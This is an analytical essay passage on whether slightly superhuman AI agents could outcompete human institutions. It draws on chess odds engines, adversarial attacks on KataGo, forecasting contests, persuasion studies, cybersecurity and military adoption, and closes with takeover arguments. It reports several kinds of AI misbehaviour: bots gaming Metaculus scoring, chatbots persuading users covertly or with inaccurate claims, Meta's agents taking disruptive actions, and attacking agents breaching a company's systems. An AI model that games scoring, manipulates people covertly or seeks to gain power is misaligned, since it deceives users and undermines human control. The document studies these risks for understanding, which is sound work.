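Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rivals can use theft and sabotage against a leader. They also note that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI did not provide a decisive advantage, since the losers might catch up in time. The belief that AI does provide one can give other states a reason to start a preventive war. A leader might therefore face the strongest efforts to stop it before its lead is large enough to overcome them.

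The gap between proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, shows how quickly followers catch up today. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight release and the date a public proprietary model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

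By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. After every release, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so figures taken on release day make followers look closer than they usually are.

These lags have changed little since 2024, but the same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, the leading model's horizon is 26% longer than that of a model 70 days behind. If they double every 3.6 months, it is 56% longer. At the faster rate, a 93-day lag makes the leader's horizon 1.8 times as long, nearly the difference between an agent that is 99.5% reliable at each step and one that is 99% reliable.

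Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure from METR's data. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that they lag closed models by 4.4 months and that closed models' horizons are 1.74 times as long. It also finds that horizons are doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That now looks unlikely, because METR's newer estimate has horizons doubling every 3.6 months for the best public models.

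Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' real advantage is probably longer than 93 days. How much they can do with it depends on how long the contest lasts. Three months would be an enormous lead in a race to exploit a software flaw, but even America's four-year atomic monopoly did not bring lasting dominance.

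## How far skill replaces material in games

The value of ability alone is easier to measure in games than in war or business, where the abler side usually differs from its rival in numbers, money or position too. A strong chess player can give odds by removing a knight, a rook or a queen from their own side before the game begins. If the two players then win equally often, the difference in skill is worth as much as the missing piece.

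### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected and fall when the player does worse. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. The Elo formula is the same as Tullock's contest success function with a decisiveness parameter of 1, if strength grows tenfold with every 400 points. On that scale, a 10% edge in strength is a lead of only about 17 points.

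In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes an amateur's attempt to beat Stockfish 14, a chess engine rated about 3,550. titotal's own rating of about 1,100 implies one chance in 500 against a master and one in 1.3 million against Stockfish. The rating formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal thinks the true chance against Stockfish is probably much lower.

The chess engine Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to titotal when it played without its queen. Without both bishops, it won two games and lost two. titotal needed about 50 games to get one win when Stockfish was missing a rook, and Stockfish won every game when it was missing only a knight.

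A rook is usually counted as five points and two bishops as six, so the results differ far more than the material does. The extra rook starts in a corner and can do little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the material difference.

titotal's method was to trade pieces whenever possible. A full set of pieces and pawns is worth 39 points, so a player with an extra queen starts with 39 against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have lost their knights and bishops, the count is 27 against 18 and the lead is 50%. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

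Material is worth more to players who know how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman on which players would be evenly matched if the stronger one gave up a knight. The last column shows what the stronger player would expect to score without the handicap:

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Gap | Expected score with equal material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 | 97% |
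| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 | 91% |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 | 85% |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 | 76% |

Among average eight-year-olds, Kaufman thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 points, because both players will soon lose pieces by accident anyway.

### Engines that play from behind

A group of volunteers has adapted the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero to start games without a piece such as its queen, which Stockfish was not built to do. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which the adapted engine started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 of 18 games. The best earlier result at the same speed and odds was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins in 21 games against grandmasters.

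Kaufman (2025) describes Leela's games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The other results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The time column gives each player's minutes for the game and the seconds added after each move.

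| Leela gives up | Opponent | Time | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2,714 | mostly 3 + 2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
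| Two knights | Mostly weaker players in Jerusalem | 90 + 30 | 1, 3, 1 | 50% |
| Queen for a knight | Felix Xie, international master | 3 + 1 | 32 points to 25 | 56% |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster rated over 2,700 at blitz | 3 + 1 | 14 points to 20 | 41% |

Nakamura also drew a match against Leela at queen odds, with even less time on the clock.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in long games against its engine, a person needs a rating of about 2,600 to break even with an extra knight and about 2,400 with an extra rook. The best engines are rated around 3,500, so a knight offsets a lead of roughly 900 points and a rook roughly 1,100. These figures are approximate because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

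A small edge in skill makes up for very little material. On the same page, a knight is worth about three times as much as the pawn in front of the king's bishop. If rating points scale in proportion, that pawn should offset about 200 points, a third of the 600 in the top row of Kaufman's list. A player who is 100 points better, and would score 64% on equal terms, would therefore be at a disadvantage after giving up even that pawn.

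Extra time helps the weaker side much as extra material does. At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in the long games in Jerusalem. In those games it still moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 opponents at once on a home computer. Part of the gap arose because weaker players there often accepted early draws. Against titled players alone, Leela performed at 2,417, a gap of about 490 points, which is close to the usual difference between blitz and slow chess.

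Leela usually won the material back gradually, as its opponents' small errors reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake made the game close. In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook beat it while playing below 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. In the queen-for-knight games, people needed more than 70 moves on average to win, so one extra second per move added over a minute to the three they started with.

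People also improved with practice. Xiong had a losing record on the first day but finished ahead, and he credited his experience of playing very fast games against the queen-odds version. Casual online games may overstate Leela's strength because, according to the study *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, people who start winning tend to stop or choose harder odds, and many copy the program's speed and play worse as a result. The matches in Jerusalem had prize money and supervised players, so they are better evidence.

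### Playing against likely mistakes

An ordinary chess engine looks for the move that does best against the strongest replies. If it starts without a queen, every move loses against those replies, so it has little reason to prefer a position full of traps to a quiet one. Searching further ahead can make this worse, because the engine finds the flaw in a trap that a person would have fallen into.

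Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested a way round this at queen odds. The engine first takes a shallow look at the opponent's possible replies and records how much attention each one received. It then keeps those proportions fixed while it goes on analysing its own moves. Replies that look good at a glance but are really mistakes therefore keep their place in the calculation. These are the win rates of both methods against the same opponent:

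| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Using 25 times as much computation lowered the win rate by ten percentage points with ordinary search but raised it by 24 percentage points with a new method, search-contempt. The new method also added about 150 rating points to Leela's results against people online.

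Training also helps. Marcogio9 explains that the developers adjusted Leela's neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, using knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players. The program imitates a grandmaster for smaller odds and a master for queen odds, according to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

Some of what Leela does would work against anyone. Kaufman points out that the side with less material should avoid even trades whoever the opponent is, since being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. But he expects Leela to have a smaller advantage over ordinary engines when the opponent is a traditional chess program than when it is a person or a program that imitates people. Much of Leela's skill at odds therefore comes from exploiting the mistakes people tend to make.

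In titotal's experiment, an amateur rated 1,100 could easily beat Stockfish with an extra queen. But a person now needs to be nearly an international master to break even in blitz at the same odds against Leela, which has trained for them. The short time limit explains some of the difference. Even so, the material needed to stop a superhuman player depends heavily on whether that player has trained to play with less of it.

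### Handicap stones and poker hands

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with several stones already in place. Each stone is a small part of a long game, so handicap stones measure differences in skill more finely than chess pieces do. By one informal estimate, the best professionals would win about half their games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, if they started with three or four stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues think a professional who started with nine would beat any person or program almost every time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

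Even perfect play can replace only a limited amount of material. A player who is behind can catch up only through the opponent's mistakes, and a strong opponent with a large lead makes too few. As the weaker player improves, the handicap needed for an even game shrinks, because that player is closer to perfect play.

A skill edge takes much longer to show in poker than in chess, because the cards decide most individual hands. If a player gains an average of 5p per hand, but a typical hand swings the result by £10 in either direction, the player has about a 52% chance of being ahead after 100 hands, 69% after 10,000 and 94% after 100,000. In chess, a lead of about 14 rating points gives a player an expected score of 52% in a single game.

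Poker programs have beaten professionals. Wang and colleagues mention a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and shifts towards choices that would have done better. In two-player poker, this approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Such a program does not need a model of its opponent's mistakes, but it wins less from a bad player than a program that targets those mistakes. Leela's odds versions do target mistakes, taking risks that a perfect opponent would punish.

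### Better judgement or faster control

Chess programs win by choosing better moves, although people choose worse ones when they are short of time. In real-time games, a program can also win by acting faster and more precisely. When DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players ten games to none in December 2018, it could view the whole visible map at once and direct several groups of soldiers with great precision, while a person has to move a camera and click on each group. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to use the camera, but one game is weak evidence of how much of the earlier advantage came from control.

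In a 2020 competition of simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the American military research agency, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced fighter pilot 15–0. CNAS's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) attributes the result partly to gunshots fired while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other. These shots last a split second, and one fighter pilot called them "almost impossible" for people. Pilots may not practise them in training because of the risk of collision.

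The program showed a kind of judgement by discovering this tactic without instruction. But the tactic worked because the program could aim in time and because a collision in a simulator carries no risk of death, so the score doesn't show that the program was better at planning a fight. A fairer test of planning would limit the program to human reaction times and accuracy, then count how many fights it still won.

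The source of an advantage may not affect the result of a contest, since an aircraft that hits first wins whether its pilot planned well or aimed well. But knowing the source helps predict other contests, because fine control helps only where split seconds count, while better planning could also help in a negotiation or a long campaign.

### Weak players that beat superhuman ones

Elo ratings rest on the assumption that if one player beats a second, who beats a third, the first will also beat the third. Wang and colleagues found an exception in Go by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The program lost to human amateurs but won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any person.

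The attacking program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%. That estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. People easily learn to see the danger, but KataGo trained by playing against itself, and neither side in those games exploited the weakness.

Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, and the network stayed the same while the attacker learned. Once the method was known, people could use it without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, which should have made it unbeatable.

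KataGo's developers responded by including positions from the attack in its training. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested stronger defences. Here are the results of the ring attacks, including one figure from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*:

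| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of this training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, new attacks added to training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

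The attackers differ between rows, so the rise in 2024 does not mean KataGo had become weaker. More search helps, but at 10 million steps a move takes over an hour on expensive home equipment, and the undefended version still lost most of its games.

The last row comes from an arms race in which the defender trained against each new attacker and learned to beat every one it had met, usually more than 95% of the time. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh attacker using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. This attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. They also replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the ring attack beat that too.

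These defences made attacks harder without removing the weakness. An attacker still needs to find only one variation that the defender handles badly. This is easier against a fixed network, which doesn't learn from its losses, than against a person, who would probably start looking for the trick after losing to it twice.

Leela and the Go attackers both benefit from training against a particular kind of opponent. Leela is far better than people at chess, and it exploits their errors to make up for starting with fewer pieces. The Go attackers are worse than amateurs at Go, but they can beat a superhuman program just by exploiting its errors. General skill is therefore a poor predictor of who will win when one side has been able to study the other closely.

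### Fixed rules, visible boards and two players

Chess probably understates how much numbers matter in other contests. A player with an extra rook still makes only one move per turn, whereas an army with extra soldiers can have them all shoot at once if there is room. It is therefore risky to equate an extra rook or queen with a percentage advantage in troops or money.

The rules also stop either side from adding to its options. Chess players can't invent a new piece or refuse to fight, and both can see the whole board. Poker has hidden cards, but everyone knows which cards are in the deck. titotal argues that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but that its opponents could also have a resource advantage far larger than a queen. Secrecy can also help the weaker side, as when guerrillas can see soldiers without being seen.

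Two-player games have no third parties, but in real contests rivals can ally against the leader. A player who can win over a third party may need no advantage in fighting.

Games also allow far more practice than most real contests do. Joshi notes that AlphaZero, the program on which Leela's design is based, learned from 44 million games against itself. By December 2025, Leela's odds versions had played over a million games online. No one can fight the same takeover battle or war a million times. A program could practise in simulations instead, but its edge would depend on how closely the simulations matched the real opponents and conditions.

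## How AI agents now fare against human experts and institutions

AI systems now compete with people in contests much less structured than chess. In forecasting, the best systems match leading human teams. In written argument, they beat world-champion debaters, and in computer security, they find flaws faster than people can fix them. But most of these results come from contests with experts who worked alone or in small groups. An AI agent seeking power or profit would also face institutions such as states, armies and companies, with all their resources, rules and tools.

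### Why an institution is harder to beat than an expert

An institution can outperform an AI system that beats each of its members, because it can pool their judgments. Suppose the AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time and each human expert does so 70% of the time. If the experts' errors are independent, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote among nine is right 90% of the time. Real experts share some of their errors, so they gain less from voting. The AI's owner can pool copies too, but AI models' errors overlap even more than people's do.

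Institutions also have reserves. A debater who loses an argument has lost, while a political campaign can hold another thousand conversations the next day.

Institutions can also change the rules. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, found that some bot makers were inflating their scores on questions with whole-number answers by having their bots put no probability on the fractions in between. Human entrants could not easily do this on the site's forms. Metaculus changed the format of those questions, and the advantage disappeared.

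Finally, an institution can buy the same tools, whereas a grandmaster may not consult a chess engine during a game. If a ministry's analysts forecast worse than an AI system, the ministry can subscribe to it, and a rival AI agent then needs an edge over the analysts and their AI together.

### Why bigger teams of agents can do worse

AI developers can run many copies of an agent, but greater numbers gave AI no advantage in a forecasting test reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Metaculus pooled bots' forecasts and scored them against a team of ten professional forecasters, where 0 is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. A score of −12 means that when the professionals gave a 50% probability to what actually happened, the bots typically gave about 44%.

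Metaculus combines a team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median, which protects the team against a few bad members but not against a mediocre majority. In the spring round, teams of up to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

These bots never had to work together. Agents on a joint project spend time coordinating, and the total time this takes can grow faster than the team. If each agent spends 1% of its time keeping up with each teammate, 50 agents do the work of about 25 independent ones, and 100 agents do the work of one. Human organisations avoid this by using managers, so most people deal with only a few colleagues. AI teams can do the same, but a coordinating agent can pass its mistakes on to all the others.

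Errors also spread when agents build on each other's work, and small risks add up as they do over a long chain of steps. If each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of making a mistake that the rest rely on, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%.

In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (2026), the blogger Pawel Jozefiak tested whether variety makes a team better by comparing five agents that had different roles and information with five identical ones. The varied team did better on 9 of the 14 nights, but if the teams were equally good, it would still win at least 9 about one time in five. Its average squared error was also lower, at 0.0225 against 0.0275, but someone who gave the same probability every time would have done as well as either team. Jozefiak blamed a base rate (the usual frequency of an event) that he had got wrong by a factor of 15, which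 variety couldn't correct because every agent relied on it.

### Forecasting

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast about fifty events, such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports that by 20 August a bot led the summer contest with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

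Luck has a large effect on a contest of fifty questions, and the winner of a large field is usually lucky as well as good. Astral Codex Ten judged people and AI to be statistically tied even when people were still ahead. Wilson's comparison is better evidence about a small edge because it compares two teams on every question instead of looking at who finished first. The last column below converts each score into a probability.

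| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals | Bots' typical forecast where professionals gave 50% to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Based on Wilson's significance test, the true difference could be about six points in either direction, so the bots may already be slightly better than the professionals or still slightly worse. Individually, the professionals still led. Four of the ten beat every bot, and the professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

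The professionals were a group of more than ten experts. In the spring round, they had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see what the professionals thought. The bots therefore tied with something like a small institution, though one without a budget or research staff.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. In one case involving the US Federal Reserve, the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts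 and were right. The company also says that AI has not matched its forecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point about markets is relevant. A market price pools the judgement of everyone who bets. None of the more than 500 forecasters listed on ForecastBench has demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown. An AI that matches the best individuals may therefore have no edge over a good market.

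AI companies that get ahead in forecasting do not stay ahead for long. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised systems, so rivals have so far caught up before the lead could compound. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but soon almost any organisation will be able to get forecasts of similar quality from a general chatbot.

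We know less about how well AI makes the forecasts that strategy needs most. A general or chief executive wants to know what will happen if they take a particular action. Alexander lists these conditional forecasts among the open problems, and they are hard to score because nobody can observe the results of actions that weren't taken.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about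 something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders could win £1,000, on top of a bonus for each conversation. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could be due to chance. The most persuasive individual in the first two experiments moved opinion by an estimated 9.9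 points, compared with about 14 for the AI.

The AI won mainly by writing more. Debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54-word replies, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The AI's advantage was in speed more than in judgement, like AlphaStar's in controlling its StarCraft units.

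Extra speed also brings diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, but its persuasive effect was only about 40% larger. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed against an AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had collected over £800,000. Each audience member had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI's advantage therefore extends to what people do, at least when very little money is at stake. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political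 behaviour.

The experimenters disabled copying and pasting, so the canvassers and debaters could not use prepared answers or an AI's help, as a real campaign could. A campaign that lost ground to an AI could also adopt the same model within days. Rival campaigns would then be evenly matched, but the companies that supply the models would still have an advantage over them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

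### Why persuasion has not compounded

The effects of a conversation wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their audience again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In an earlier study with a weaker model, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), about two-fifths of the effect remained after one month.

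An AI that talks to the same person every day might make up for this by repetition. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

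The open conversation confirms that AI can persuade people who sit down to discuss a subject. But a chatbot can't make its users do that, which is why Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy. Their covert chatbot had to wait until the subject was relevant, and economic policy may not come up often when people are asking for recipes or help with emails. The result might be different for a subject that people raise every day.

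Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat persuasion as two steps, because voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Suppose an AI moves each person it talks to by 14 points and a canvasser moves each by 7, but one voter in ten will talk to the canvasser and only one in fifty to the AI. The canvasser then shifts average opinion by 0.7 points and the AI by only 0.28, even though the AI is twice as persuasive in each conversation.

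AI compares well with current campaign methods at persuading people who read what it writes. Chen, Kalla and Le (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models did best and Grok worst. Yet Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) argues that no similar effect has appeared outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. Simon (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026) also expects that persuasive ability will be hard to turn into influence.

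The absence of visible effects is weaker evidence than the experiments, because rival campaigns may be cancelling each other out and a successful covert operation would be hard to spot. People can also adapt. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes one defence that takes little effort. For now, AI has a large edge in persuasion within a conversation, but limited reach and fading memories keep that edge from building up.

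### Finding software flaws and fixing them

In computer security, AI helps both attackers and defenders, and the opponents are usually organisations. The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

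Although the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady, the number rose from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The steady share suggests that AI has not yet made the average flaw more likely to lead to an attack. Many of the new discoveries may be in obscure software, or too minor for attackers to bother with.

Fixing software flaws is now slower than finding them, so a defender gains little from finding twice as many if the same few people have to fix them. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, but few organisations have Microsoft's staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws found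 by Anthropic's AI. The review counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. If those figures are up to date, only about 4% of the reported flaws have been fixed.

The most public race between attackers and defenders took place in October. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

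They could respond this way only because they controlled their own sites. Temporarily giving up some service left attackers with fewer targets. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The defenders seem to have matched the attackers this time, but five days is too short to rule out quieter break-ins that came to light later.

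Attacking agents did better in a disputed intrusion at Anthropic. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached its models, source code or customers' conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

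Cathedral benefits from making the break-in look serious and Anthropic from making it look minor, but they agree that agents got into the systems of a company with unusually good access to AI. They also seem to agree on roughly where the agents stopped, since Cathedral's claims concern business records and not the models. A large organisation has many ways in, including through its suppliers. But it can also keep its most valuable assets behind further barriers, so that one break-in does not give access to everything.

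### An army that had the tools

Owning a capable AI system does not guarantee results. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts the obstacles into eight categories: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Steckler draws on his service as an army aviation officer and on interviews in the United States and Ukraine.

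Steckler's most striking example is the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. Image-recognition software had raised the number of targets that American forces could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the figures are comparable, most of the new capacity went unused, presumably because aircraft, munitions or commanders' approval limited the number of strikes. In Steckler's judgement, even the strikes that took place did not bring strategic success.

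Physical weapons have been harder still to introduce. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, mostly drones of a model that costs about $100,000 each. Comparable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The programme had no budget of its own, so it had to rely on the services' slow contracting, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. It also gave units no new doctrine for using them.

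An institution can even fail to repeat its own success. In Iraq in 2006, an American task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander recalls that the mission success rate rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairings permanent with the Shadow, an ageing drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army still kept the arrangement until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion partly for its commitment to the idea. The officers who knew the pairing was failing had few ways to report it and little to gain by doing so.

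According to a summary of an Ars Technica report in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% as it replaced people with AI agents. The agents had taken what the report called "large-scale, disruptive actions".

Ukraine shows how much faster an institution can adapt when its survival is at stake. Its commanders also resisted cheap drones until Russia's early lead left them no choice. The country then cut the time it takes to test and approve a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks. AI-assisted navigation, available from one Ukrainian company for about $300 per drone, has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One soldier told Steckler that if something doesn't work, "we simply stop using it." But every drone still needs a human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025.

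Steckler expects a major war to remove most of America's political and bureaucratic obstacles quickly, and its cultural ones more slowly. Building factories and training people would take longer. American drone makers still depend on Chinese batteries, motors and rare earths, and an emergency order can't create supplies that don't exist. How well an institution copes with a slightly better opponent therefore depends partly on how much warning it gets. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, yet it still rushed the B-29 bomber into service so fast that engine trouble destroyed more of them than the enemy did.

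## Whether slightly superhuman AI agents could outcompete human institutions

Some writers on AI risk expect that AI agents only slightly more capable than the best human groups would end human control soon after they appear, despite the advantages institutions have. Others think such an edge would have little effect, because people would use AI too.

### The argument that a slight edge is enough

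*Not all capabilities will be created equal* defines strategically superhuman agents by what they can achieve in the real world. It lists the skills of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting what people and organisations will do, building coalitions, and pursuing a plan for years while adjusting it as conditions change. An agent can be very bad at everything else, because it can pay or persuade people to do other tasks, such as solving a Rubik's cube.

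The essay mainly argues that AI agents will not pose existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its control over its future) until they reach human level at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards. People would then be safe only if the agents had compatible goals, or if people could measure and limit the agents' capabilities. Otherwise, the essay predicts that humans will become "more like pawns than players". The change need not be dramatic at first, but the danger becomes acute once machines can replace human labour, because people may then be left without the resources they need to live.

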